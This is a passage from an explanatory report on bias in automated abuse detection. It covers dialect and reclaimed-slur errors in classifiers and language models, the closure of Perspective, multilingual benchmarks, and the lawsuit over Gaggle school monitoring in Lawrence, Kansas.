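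The same team tested the labelling step. They hired workers to judge 1,351 tweets, and told some of them each tweet's likely dialect, others the writer's likely race, and the rest neither. Workers told neither said an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for those told the likely dialect and 30.1% for those told the likely race.

Besides naming the dialect, however, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some workers may have given the labels they thought were expected. Sap and colleagues mention that people may also have wanted not to seem prejudiced. The experiment shows that the same tweet can receive a different label when the instructions change, but it is weaker evidence that the workers came to understand the dialect.

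Swearing seems to account for much of the problem. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted 75,023 tweets from the larger dataset into 30 topics by the words they contained. Most topics had little connection with either AAE or abuse labels. Two were common in tweets labelled abusive, but only one of them looks much like bullying. It mixed angry outbursts, pornography and personal attacks such as wishing someone dead, and was slightly less common in AAE. The other consisted largely of casual cursing and was strongly associated with AAE.

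Labellers' beliefs also matter, though perhaps only a little for posts in AAE. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were also more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so their beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. In a second study with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive than others did.

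Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Hiring more Black labellers may therefore do little by itself, and Sap and colleagues recommend including people who speak AAE or know its vocabulary. The much stronger result for anti-Black posts suggests that a classifier trained on labels from people with racist beliefs could overlook abuse of Black users as well as flag their jokes.

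### What a doubled error rate does to 100,000 messages

Suppose that 1,000 people who write standard English and 1,000 who write AAE each send 100 harmless messages a week, so each group sends 100,000. If a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% for the first group and 2% for the second, it wrongly flags 1,000 messages a week from the first group and 2,000 from the second.

The difference grows if the platform suspends anyone who gets three flags in a week. If the errors fall at random, it will wrongly suspend about 79 people in the first group and 323 in the second. Doubling the error rate roughly quadruples the suspensions here because each suspension takes three separate errors. Real errors would not be random, since a person whose usual greeting contains a flagged word would be flagged every day. The suspensions would therefore fall on fewer people, mainly those who use the dialect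 most.

The flags also become less reliable. If each group also sends 100 bullying messages and the classifier catches 90, about 8% of the flags are correct for the first group and 4% for the second. A teacher who sees only the number of alerts may conclude that the AAE speakers behave nearly twice as badly.

A doubled rate is a cautious assumption, since the false positive rate for AAE in Sap and colleagues' labelled test data was between five and six times the rate for white-aligned English.

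### Attempts to remove the bias

Xia and colleagues tried to train an abuse classifier that does not rely on dialect. In their system, an encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. Training adjusts the encoder so that the classifier is accurate and the adversary does no better than chance. Ideally, the numbers then retain the signs of abuse but not of dialect.

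On the 100,000-tweet dataset, training the system to remove traces of dialect reduced the share of harmless AAE tweets marked as offensive from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by about one point. On the 25,000-tweet dataset, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute the increase to the small number of harmless AAE tweets in that dataset, where labellers had marked 97% of the AAE test tweets as toxic. When they continued the training to remove more traces of dialect, the system also became much worse at recognising abuse. If almost all tweets in a dialect are labelled abusive, a program can hardly discard information about the dialect without also losing information it uses to predict the labels.

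*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several other methods on the larger dataset. One trains the classifier alongside a second model that sees only the dialect, to make the main classifier rely less on dialect. Another keeps only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a classifier to learn, on the theory that the easy ones teach it shortcuts. The researchers measured false positives on AAE tweets and then ran each classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race.

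| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | Ratio between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Training beside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Training on the hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Correcting the labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on African American English, but it helped white authors more, so the ratio of Black to white authors' false positive rates grew. A team that checked only false positives on African American English would have missed this increase.

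Correcting the labels worked best. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. This affected 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE and could add toxic language. They would prefer to have people who know the dialect translate and label the tweets, which costs more. Even the corrected labels left Black authors with 1.5 times as many flags.

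A platform could instead give the model each post's dialect as an input, or set a higher threshold for flagging posts in AAE. Either would require the platform to guess from someone's writing whether they speak AAE, which in practice means guessing their race. The guess about race will often be wrong, since many Black Americans don't write AAE online and many other people do. Guessing also creates a record of a sensitive characteristic that the writer never disclosed.

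In their research survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn that knowing a writer's background can trigger labellers' prejudices as well as help them recognise a harmless message.

A higher threshold for AAE would also let through more bullying written in AAE, which often targets other AAE speakers. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, making a filter less sensitive to a dialect leaves its speakers with less protection. Two of the three work for a company that sells safety software, but the argument does not depend on their product. Outsiders could exploit the higher threshold too. Davidson and Bhattacharya found a racist imitation of AAE among the tweets in the casual-cursing topic, and a higher threshold might let such messages through.

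### Doubts about the measurements

Most of the early results depend on Blodgett's software, which estimates dialect largely from vocabulary. Davidson and Bhattacharya acknowledge that it may rely on some of the same words that led labellers to mark a tweet as abusive. If a swear word raises both the AAE score and the chance of an abuse label, the two will correlate even if labellers have no difficulty with the rest of the dialect. The score is also a poor guide to an individual's race. In the data with self-reported race, it correlated only 0.21 with being African American.

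Differences in vocabulary explain part of the gap. The n-word in its "-a" spelling, which many Black Americans use among themselves without hostility, appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets that Davidson and colleagues studied and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When they compared only tweets containing that word, most differences shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet set was 0.9 times as likely to mark a Black-aligned tweet as hate speech as a white-aligned one, but 1.2 times as likely to mark it as offensive. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the largest dataset was 2.7 times as likely to label Black-aligned tweets "hate speech". It gave almost every tweet containing the word one of its two abuse labels in both groups, so the difference was in the severity of the label.

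Nobody had checked whether the millions of unlabelled tweets were harmless. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a real difference in abuse. If AAE tweets contain more swearing, a rule against swearing would flag them more often without misreading them. This objection has less force for cyberbullying, because swearing that isn't aimed at anyone is not bullying in any dialect.

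The tests on authors who reported their own race avoid the problem of estimating dialect, and they still show a gap of about 1.5 times in one study and 1.7 times in the other. These figures seem safer to quote than "twice", although they also depend on the assumption that Black and white authors are equally likely to write something abusive.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) shows how much the choice of test messages can affect measured bias in hate speech classifiers built on language models. The sentences at issue here are about Black people, but not necessarily written in AAE. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences were matched, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the model's 13 false positives were sentences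 with reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. This explains part of the gap, but users still lose harmless posts when a classifier removes them over reclaimed slurs.

### Current language models

The gap persists in language models. The clearest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and AAE, keeping the content the same, so the study did not have to estimate dialect. He then asked 19 models from nine organisations whether each message was toxic and whether it expressed anger. The models, tested between January and March 2026, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

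Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, by about nine percentage points on average. All 19 were more likely to detect anger in them, by an average of 15 points. The gap against AAE was much larger, averaging 77 points, when Törnberg asked the models whether a text sounded professional. The models may have learned to avoid labelling a dialect toxic more than labelling it unprofessional, but the two questions are too different for the figures to prove this.

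Twenty message pairs is a small sample, and because Törnberg added AAE features systematically from a list, the messages may contain more of them than ordinary speech does. Companies have since released newer models. Still, differences in topic cannot easily explain the result, because the messages in each pair had the same content. Almost every model also erred in the same direction.

Grammar seems to play a part as well as vocabulary. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six openly available models favoured standard English even when the user wrote in AAE, and that sentence structure was the strongest trigger for this preference. The study measured which dialect the models favour, not what they flag as offensive, and its AAE tweets again came from Blodgett's collection. The finding still suggests that removing swear words from a test would not eliminate the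 difference.

Older classifiers also remain available. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested ToxicBERT, which misclassified the housemate's joke about the dishes as a threat, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the program flagged more of the AAE tweets at nearly every threshold. Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless and did not match their content, and acknowledges that some may have been toxic. The study therefore adds little to the 2019 studies beyond the finding that a well-known program still has the problem.

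Other systems show a much smaller gap or none. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators with harmless requests in several dialects. PromptGuard blocked 44% of the AAE requests, 23 percentage points more than in standard English. SLD blocked fewer than 1% and did not block AAE more often than standard English. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how software handles reclaimed slurs, also found that whether a post stays up depends heavily on whose software the platform uses.

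*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found a different pattern when chatbots answered users' questions. Google's Gemma-3 gave evasive answers to 28.6% of questions when the user's profile identified them as Black, compared with 20.0% when it identified them as white. When the only clue was the user's writing, the rates were 5.3% for AAE and 4.3% for the white comparison group. A model can therefore react much more to a stated race than to a dialect. This doesn't contradict Törnberg's result, because avoiding a question is a different task from judging whether a message is abusive.

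Törnberg warns that changing models will not reliably remove the bias, and that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal it. The human labels may contain the same mistake. A school or platform would learn more by asking AAE speakers to write pairs of messages with the same meaning, only one of them in AAE. It could then run both versions through its own system at its usual threshold and count how often only the AAE version triggers an alert.

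## Drag queens' tweets and the difference between insult and affection

Drag queens are known for trading friendly insults. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) tested how Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, would score this kind of talk, using tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts did.

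Linguists call such talk "mock impoliteness". Dias Oliva and colleagues draw on research that describes it as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper on detecting reclaimed slurs, adds that it promotes solidarity within the group. Classifiers tend to misclassify it because most of their training examples of a slur come from outsiders, who usually mean it as an attack.

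Some drag queens' accounts scored higher than some white nationalists' accounts, but this doesn't mean that the average drag queen scored above the average white nationalist. The researchers also measured scores, not deletions. But a site that removed the highest-scoring accounts first would have removed some drag queens' accounts before some white nationalists' accounts.

### What Perspective measured

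Part of the explanation is that the study compared toxicity scores, which did not measure hatred itself. Perspective had a separate score for attacks on people's identity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, so a white nationalist who writes politely can get a low toxicity score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Perspective systematically missed hate that readers recognise only with background knowledge.

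Jigsaw's published definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. A friendly insult should therefore pass, since it drives nobody away. However, the people who labelled Jigsaw's training data were told they could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Perspective also scored each text on its own, so an insult received the same score whether it came from a friend or a stranger.

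The toxicity scores were also hard to interpret. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe them as the estimated share of people who would find a comment toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores matched any such agreement among readers. Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability of toxicity in that collection, the odds are 4 to 1. On a site where only 1% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

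Words for groups of people also raised the scores. In an early evaluation for Jigsaw, Lucas Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. People who attack gay men use the word "gay", so it is overrepresented in abusive training examples. If 10% of all training comments are toxic but 60% of those with the word "gay" are, a classifier will match more of the labels by raising the score of any comment that contains the word, including one in which a man mentions that he is gay. Drag queens' tweets probably scored higher both because of their jokes and because of the words they use for themselves.

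Dixon's team tested for this with template sentences that differed only in the word for the group, so any difference in score had to come from that word. Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition on it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers.

### The closure of Perspective

Google will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and it offers customers no help in moving to another. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media used it for their comment sections.

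Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and after it closes nobody will be able to repeat the papers' measurements. This was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When one team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The drag queen result therefore describes only the version running at the time. Later versions may have treated the same tweets better or worse, and from January nobody will be able to check by rescoring them. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a partial remedy.

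Some of Perspective's errors may persist in language models after the tool is no longer used. Companies used Perspective to filter the text on which they trained these models, and then to evaluate the models. Because it flagged reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ content too often, it removed more of that writing, and the models had fewer examples from which to learn how these communities talk. Evaluating the models with the same tool could not reveal this gap.

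Other filters have a similar fault. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers on its collection of queer slang, in which every example is harmless. A classifier used to filter Dolma, a large set of training text, marked 7.81% of the examples as toxic, and HateBERT marked 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but ordinary slang could score just as high.

Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a replacement for Perspective. Its makers should number every version and state exactly what it measures. It should consider who is speaking to whom and be independent of the systems it grades. Affected communities should help define toxicity, and several institutions should share the cost so that no single one can end the service by leaving. They think OpenAI's free moderation service has the same problem as Perspective, because the company can change the model without changing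 its name. They concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

### Sentences that share a word

A classifier can treat every slur as an attack and still score well on a large test set if the set contains few friendly uses of slurs. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests for this by pairing short hateful sentences with harmless ones that differ as little as possible. "I hate immigrants" has the counterpart "I love immigrants", and the same slur appears in both an attack and a sentence of pride or affection. A system that relies on the shared word will get one sentence in each pair wrong.

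Some of the tests are based on ideas from 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several of them complained that software flags counter-speech. The finished set has 3,728 sentences, divided into 18 hateful groups and 11 harmless ones.

In December 2020 and January 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested four systems with it. Two were classifiers they had trained on the same 25,000-tweet and 100,000-tweet datasets used in the research on African American English. The others were Perspective, assessed by its identity-attack score, and a commercial service called SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

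| Type of sentence | Trained on 25,000 tweets | Trained on 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an attack | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
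| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

SiftNinja did well on counter-speech mainly because it let almost everything through, including 91% of the hateful sentences. Yet it still flagged four out of five sentences with reclaimed slurs. Perspective misclassified all 51 that used the n-word or either of two anti-gay slurs, and its only correct answers were on sentences with "queer" or "bitch".

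Röttger and colleagues trained their two classifiers to detect only hate speech and counted tweets labelled "offensive" as harmless, so the near-perfect results for swearing don't contradict the finding that casual cursing gets AAE speakers flagged. Narrowing the label removed the errors on swearing but not those on reclaimed slurs.

These figures are now out of date. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour because the people they interviewed disagreed on when a joke is hateful. HateCheck therefore covers slurs used with pride or affection but not mock insults as such, a gap that matters for drag queens.

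### When members of a group disagree

Annotators agreed almost perfectly about the HateCheck sentences, partly because Röttger and colleagues wrote them to be clear and dropped the doubtful ones. Real posts are less clear. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They used 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women.

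On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, participants scored 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch". Even when asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, they barely agreed on whether they would report the post as hate speech (0.18). Chance and colleagues recruited a small sample through networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures may not hold for other people. Still, the low agreement makes it doubtful that a platform could settle the matter by hiring a few members of each community.

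It also complicates the audit in *Policy Over Purpose*, which used the same 300 posts. None of the eight language models tested reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. The human judges also agreed least about this language, so some of the models' disagreement with the community may reflect the lack of a settled answer. The audit's most practical finding is that giving the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their decisions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and newer models may follow definitions better.

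A more lenient filter for everything LGBTQ people read and write would not solve the problem either. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ respondents and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to mark a random comment as toxic. Someone may want her friends' jokes left alone and also want more protection from strangers.

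A system could try to infer whether the writer belongs to the group a slur targets. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether people who wrote in Italian or Spanish were LGBTQ, then used what it had learned in a detector of reclaimed slurs. The detector performed statistically no better than an ordinary classifier, and a platform that adopted this method would be guessing its users' sexual orientation, at the risk of outing a teenager.

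### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested newer systems on HateCheck and added Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The sentences in these languages came from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents. Its Hindi is written in Latin letters, like much informal Hindi online.

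The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. Two were versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The third, PolyGuard, has 7 billion.

Sabadin and colleagues measured two kinds of error. One was flagging harmless text that resembles hate, such as counter-speech, negated hate, friendly mentions of a group and swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. The other was missing hate that contains no slur, swear word or explicit insult, such as a remark that the writer would rather die than date someone from a certain group.

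| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged, lowest to highest language | Hate missed, nine languages | Hate missed, Arabic | Hate missed, romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0–53% | 54–85% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 39–62% | 19–54% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 23–50% | 15–42% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 20–31% | 9–24% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 57–69% | 1–6% | 16% | 40% |

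The small Qwen3Guard flagged 64–66% of counter-speech and 52% of reclaimed slurs. That is somewhat better than Perspective, which flagged 72% of the same reclaimed slurs in 2020, but it is still about half. The figures also depend on which labels a platform acts on. Qwen3Guard can label a text "Unsafe" or "Controversial", and if a platform acted on both labels, the small model would flag 78–85% of the harmless look-alikes in ten of the languages.

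Changing the threshold would change both error rates, so the researchers also measured how well each system ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones. They used the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences. The speakers' accuracy, averaged over the hateful and the harmless sentences, ranged from 0.70 in French to 0.99 in English.

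Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful.

PolyGuard had the best English ranking score, 0.87, but a good ranking is of limited use when the threshold is badly placed. At the study's threshold, PolyGuard caught 99.3% of the English hate but cleared only 39.3% of the look-alikes, an average of 69%. The larger Qwen3Guard had a slightly lower ranking score, 0.84, but averaged 83% at its own threshold.

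Larger models helped in nine languages, where the average ranking score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large one and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, although PolyGuard's makers had trained it on both languages. For hate missed by the large Qwen3Guard, the gap between romanised Hindi and English was 68.6 points, while the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a gap of 23.5 points between the best and worst languages.

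False positives alone give a misleading picture of detection in Hindi. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries are in another script and matched nothing. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless look-alikes in Hindi than in any other language, but they missed the most hate there.

The study has clear limits as evidence about bullying. It tested hate speech, using invented sentences, and the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots. None had more than 8 billion parameters, so much larger models might do better. HateCheck has been public since 2021 and may have been in the systems' training data, which would have inflated their scores. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, though they tested none of its products and have made their code available.

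### Whether both errors have one cause

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-removal and missed abuse both come from judging a message by its words instead of by what it does. Their clearest example is the word list. Words such as "gay" and "black" appeared in most of the hate it caught and also produced its false positives. The drag queen study fits this account too, since friends being rude to each other scored higher than some white nationalists.

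The two sizes of Qwen3Guard provide further support. In all nine languages where the larger model ranked better, it flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed less hate. In English, false positives fell from 41% to 26% and misses from 15% to 9%. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Still, a larger model might be better at two separate tasks.

The Arabic results are harder to explain this way. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless Arabic sentences than the small one (29% against 43%) but missed more hate (63% against 50%). The more likely problem is the model's limited ability in Arabic. If it can't interpret a sentence, its mistakes don't come from putting the words ahead of their purpose. Sabadin and colleagues accept that recognising behaviour requires understanding the language, and acknowledge that they have not tested whether a system designed around behaviour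 would do better.

The theory also leaves out disagreement as a cause. When members of a community differ over whether a slur is acceptable, a system that removes a post containing it has not necessarily misclassified the post. The claim of a single cause therefore seems too strong, but Sabadin and colleagues are right to conclude from it that anyone who reduces one type of error for a group should check what happened to the other. Judged only by false positives, for example, the larger Qwen3Guard would look like an improvement for Arabic speakers.

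Even a perfect score on these tests would leave much of bullying detection untested. HateCheck classes "You make me sick" as harmless when it is aimed at an individual, because it attacks no protected group, and Sabadin and colleagues excluded such sentences. A bullying detector has to judge them, but like the housemate's joke about the dishes, such a sentence cannot be judged abusive or not from its words alone.

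## School monitoring software in Lawrence, Kansas

Many American schools use similar software to monitor their students. It scans email, homework and photographs, and sends alerts to adults who can question, counsel or punish the student. Much of what the public knows about how the software works comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where students obtained records from their school district and then sued the district.

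The Lawrence school board voted unanimously in August 2023 to pay about $160,000 for three years of Gaggle, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). Gaggle is an Illinois company whose software monitors about 6 million pupils in some 1,500 districts. The district wanted the software to look for signs of self-harm, depression, drug use, cyberbullying and threats of violence.

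The board did not debate the purchase, because it was on the consent agenda, a list of routine items that members approve in a single vote. G.R. Gordon-Ross, a board member and software developer who strongly supported Gaggle, later said the purchase should never have been on that list. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* reports his remark and describes a troubled launch in November 2023. Some staff began receiving alerts at night without knowing what they were, and the district's mental health teams had missed the training. The superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologised to them in December.

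### From a pupil's document to a principal's phone

Gaggle scans the Google accounts that the district gives its pupils. The civil liberties organisation EFF describes the process in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiffs' Opposition* (2025), written for a similar case in Arizona. The scan covers emails, including attachments and links, as well as documents, images, chats and calendar entries. It runs day and night and also covers a pupil's own phone or laptop whenever the pupil is logged in to the school account. Another Gaggle tool captures what pupils type into a web browser, including drafts they never send.

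Gaggle can also scan writing by people other than the account holder. Natasha Torkzaban, then an editor of the Lawrence High School newspaper, helped a friend with a college application essay stored in the friend's personal account. Because Torkzaban was logged in to her school account, Gaggle scanned the essay and flagged it for the words "mental health".

The software checks content against a list of blocked words and uses machine learning to flag possible dangers, then sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. Gaggle says trained safety professionals remove false positives at this stage, but the Lawrence plaintiffs allege that the company outsources the work to contractors. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports criticism that these reviewers are poorly paid and have to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 200 an hour, a reviewer would have 18 seconds to assess each one.

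What happens next depends on how serious the item seems. The district told the Journal-World that there were three levels:

| Level | Examples | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Swearing and other minor offences | Nobody, but Gaggle keeps a record |
| Questionable content | Anything that may need follow-up | The school's administrators, without urgency |
| Potential student situation | Signs of suicide, violence, drug abuse or harassment | The school's administrators, at once, by phone, text and email |

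Gaggle may ask the police to check on a pupil if nobody at the school answers its urgent call, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*, an investigation by the *Seattle Times* and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025).

In its first few weeks in Lawrence, Gaggle made 408 detections, of which 188 became alerts, including nine urgent ones. The district's old filter, which was still running and only matched keywords, produced 546,572 detections over the same period. Officials could fairly say that Gaggle was far more selective, although the old filter's detections did not disturb anyone at night.

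### Messages that never arrived

Gaggle can also withhold or delete what it flags. Torkzaban and other student journalists tested this in the spring of 2024. She emailed the newspaper's adviser, falsely saying that she was worried about her mental health. The plaintiffs say the adviser never received the message. In the column *In loco parentis, or just plain loco*, media lawyer Kautsch (2025) asks what interest a school could have in flagging a problem that did not exist. This objection is weak because the software could not distinguish the test from a real message of the kind the district had paid Gaggle to find. The more serious problem is that the email did not get through. A pupil who confides in a teacher has chosen whom to tell, and if the software stops the message, she may conclude that the teacher ignored her.

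Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that Gaggle also failed to detect some of the journalists' test messages about self-harm.

That autumn another editor, Suzana Kennedy, asked the district for its records of what Gaggle had flagged. Gaggle intercepted the district's reply because the records were full of flagged words. Administrators took more than a month to tell her what had happened. The plaintiffs say that Gaggle also seized a pupil's email to his parents in April 2025.

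### What the alerts were about

Kennedy eventually got the records through a teacher. They cover November 2023 to September 2024, when Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. According to an Associated Press analysis reported by Lurye (2025) in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, school officials judged almost two thirds of these incidents to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework.

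So officials thought one alert in three was worth attention. That is much better than the 8% precision in the earlier example of a classifier with a 1% false positive rate. But Gaggle's own reviewers had already screened these alerts, so the software alone must have been less precise. The records also don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed.

An alert labelled a non-issue could still lead to an interview with an administrator. One pupil had to explain that when she wrote "I wanted to kill", she was telling her grandmother about a fly. The remaining incidents were not all dangerous either, since some ended with a teacher reprimanding a pupil for choosing the wrong words. The district reported 18 incidents to the police, about 1.5% of the total. On 1 December 2023, an alert about threatening language led to a brief lockdown at the city's other high school, Free State. Officials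 found that nobody had made a threat, but the district said the system had "worked as intended".

False alarms in Lawrence led to more than a short, friendly conversation for some pupils. If that were the only harm, two false alarms for every real problem would be acceptable to prevent a suicide. Administrators called in members of a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their images as nudity, and the software had already deleted the images from their accounts. Opal Morris told *The Washington Post* that security guards took her out of class for questioning, and that the deleted picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. Pupils who had kept copies could show that Gaggle was wrong. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that it took months to get the work back. The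 district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors.

The published Lawrence figures group alerts by urgency and outcome, but they do not show how many concerned bullying. Bryan and Lurye report that Owasso, an Oklahoma district that also uses Gaggle, received close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment. If Lawrence is similar, bullying accounts for roughly one alert in six, and most of the burden of monitoring comes from looking for other problems.

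Detection also can't make a school act on bullying it already knows about. In 2024 a nonbinary teenager at Owasso's high school died by suicide after relentless bullying by classmates. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, most of it homophobic bullying. Those families had told the school themselves, so more alerts would have added little. When reporters asked why bullying continued despite the software, the district's technology director said that one tool was not going to solve the problem.

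A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that pupils find a way round it once they know it is flagging them. This seems a particular weakness with bullying, because a bully can easily use a personal account and does not want an adult to notice, whereas a pupil in despair may half want one to.

### The lawsuit

The student journalists objected to Gaggle long before anyone sued, arguing that it exposed their notes and confidential sources to the officials they were writing about. The district agreed to exempt them in April 2024, but the plaintiffs allege that it never did. A lawyer for the pupils then formally demanded that the district stop, but it refused, and the board renewed the contract in July, according to The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High School newspaper. "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for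 the greater good," board member Anne Costello said at the meeting.

Nine current and former pupils of the two high schools sued on 1 August 2025. Seven were adults, including Torkzaban, Kennedy and Morris, and two were minors who sued through their parents. They asked for damages and a permanent order against the use of Gaggle. Their claims fall under three headings:

- **Speech.** The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects pupils' expression. The plaintiffs say that Gaggle removed lawful work and led them to stop saving creative and journalistic drafts in their school accounts.
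- **Searches.** The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The plaintiffs object that the district searched everyone's files all the time without suspecting anyone in particular.
- **The press.** The plaintiffs say that officials could see articles before publication and interfere with them. FindLaw notes that they also rely on the Kansas Student Publications Act, which leaves the content of school newspapers to the pupils who write them.

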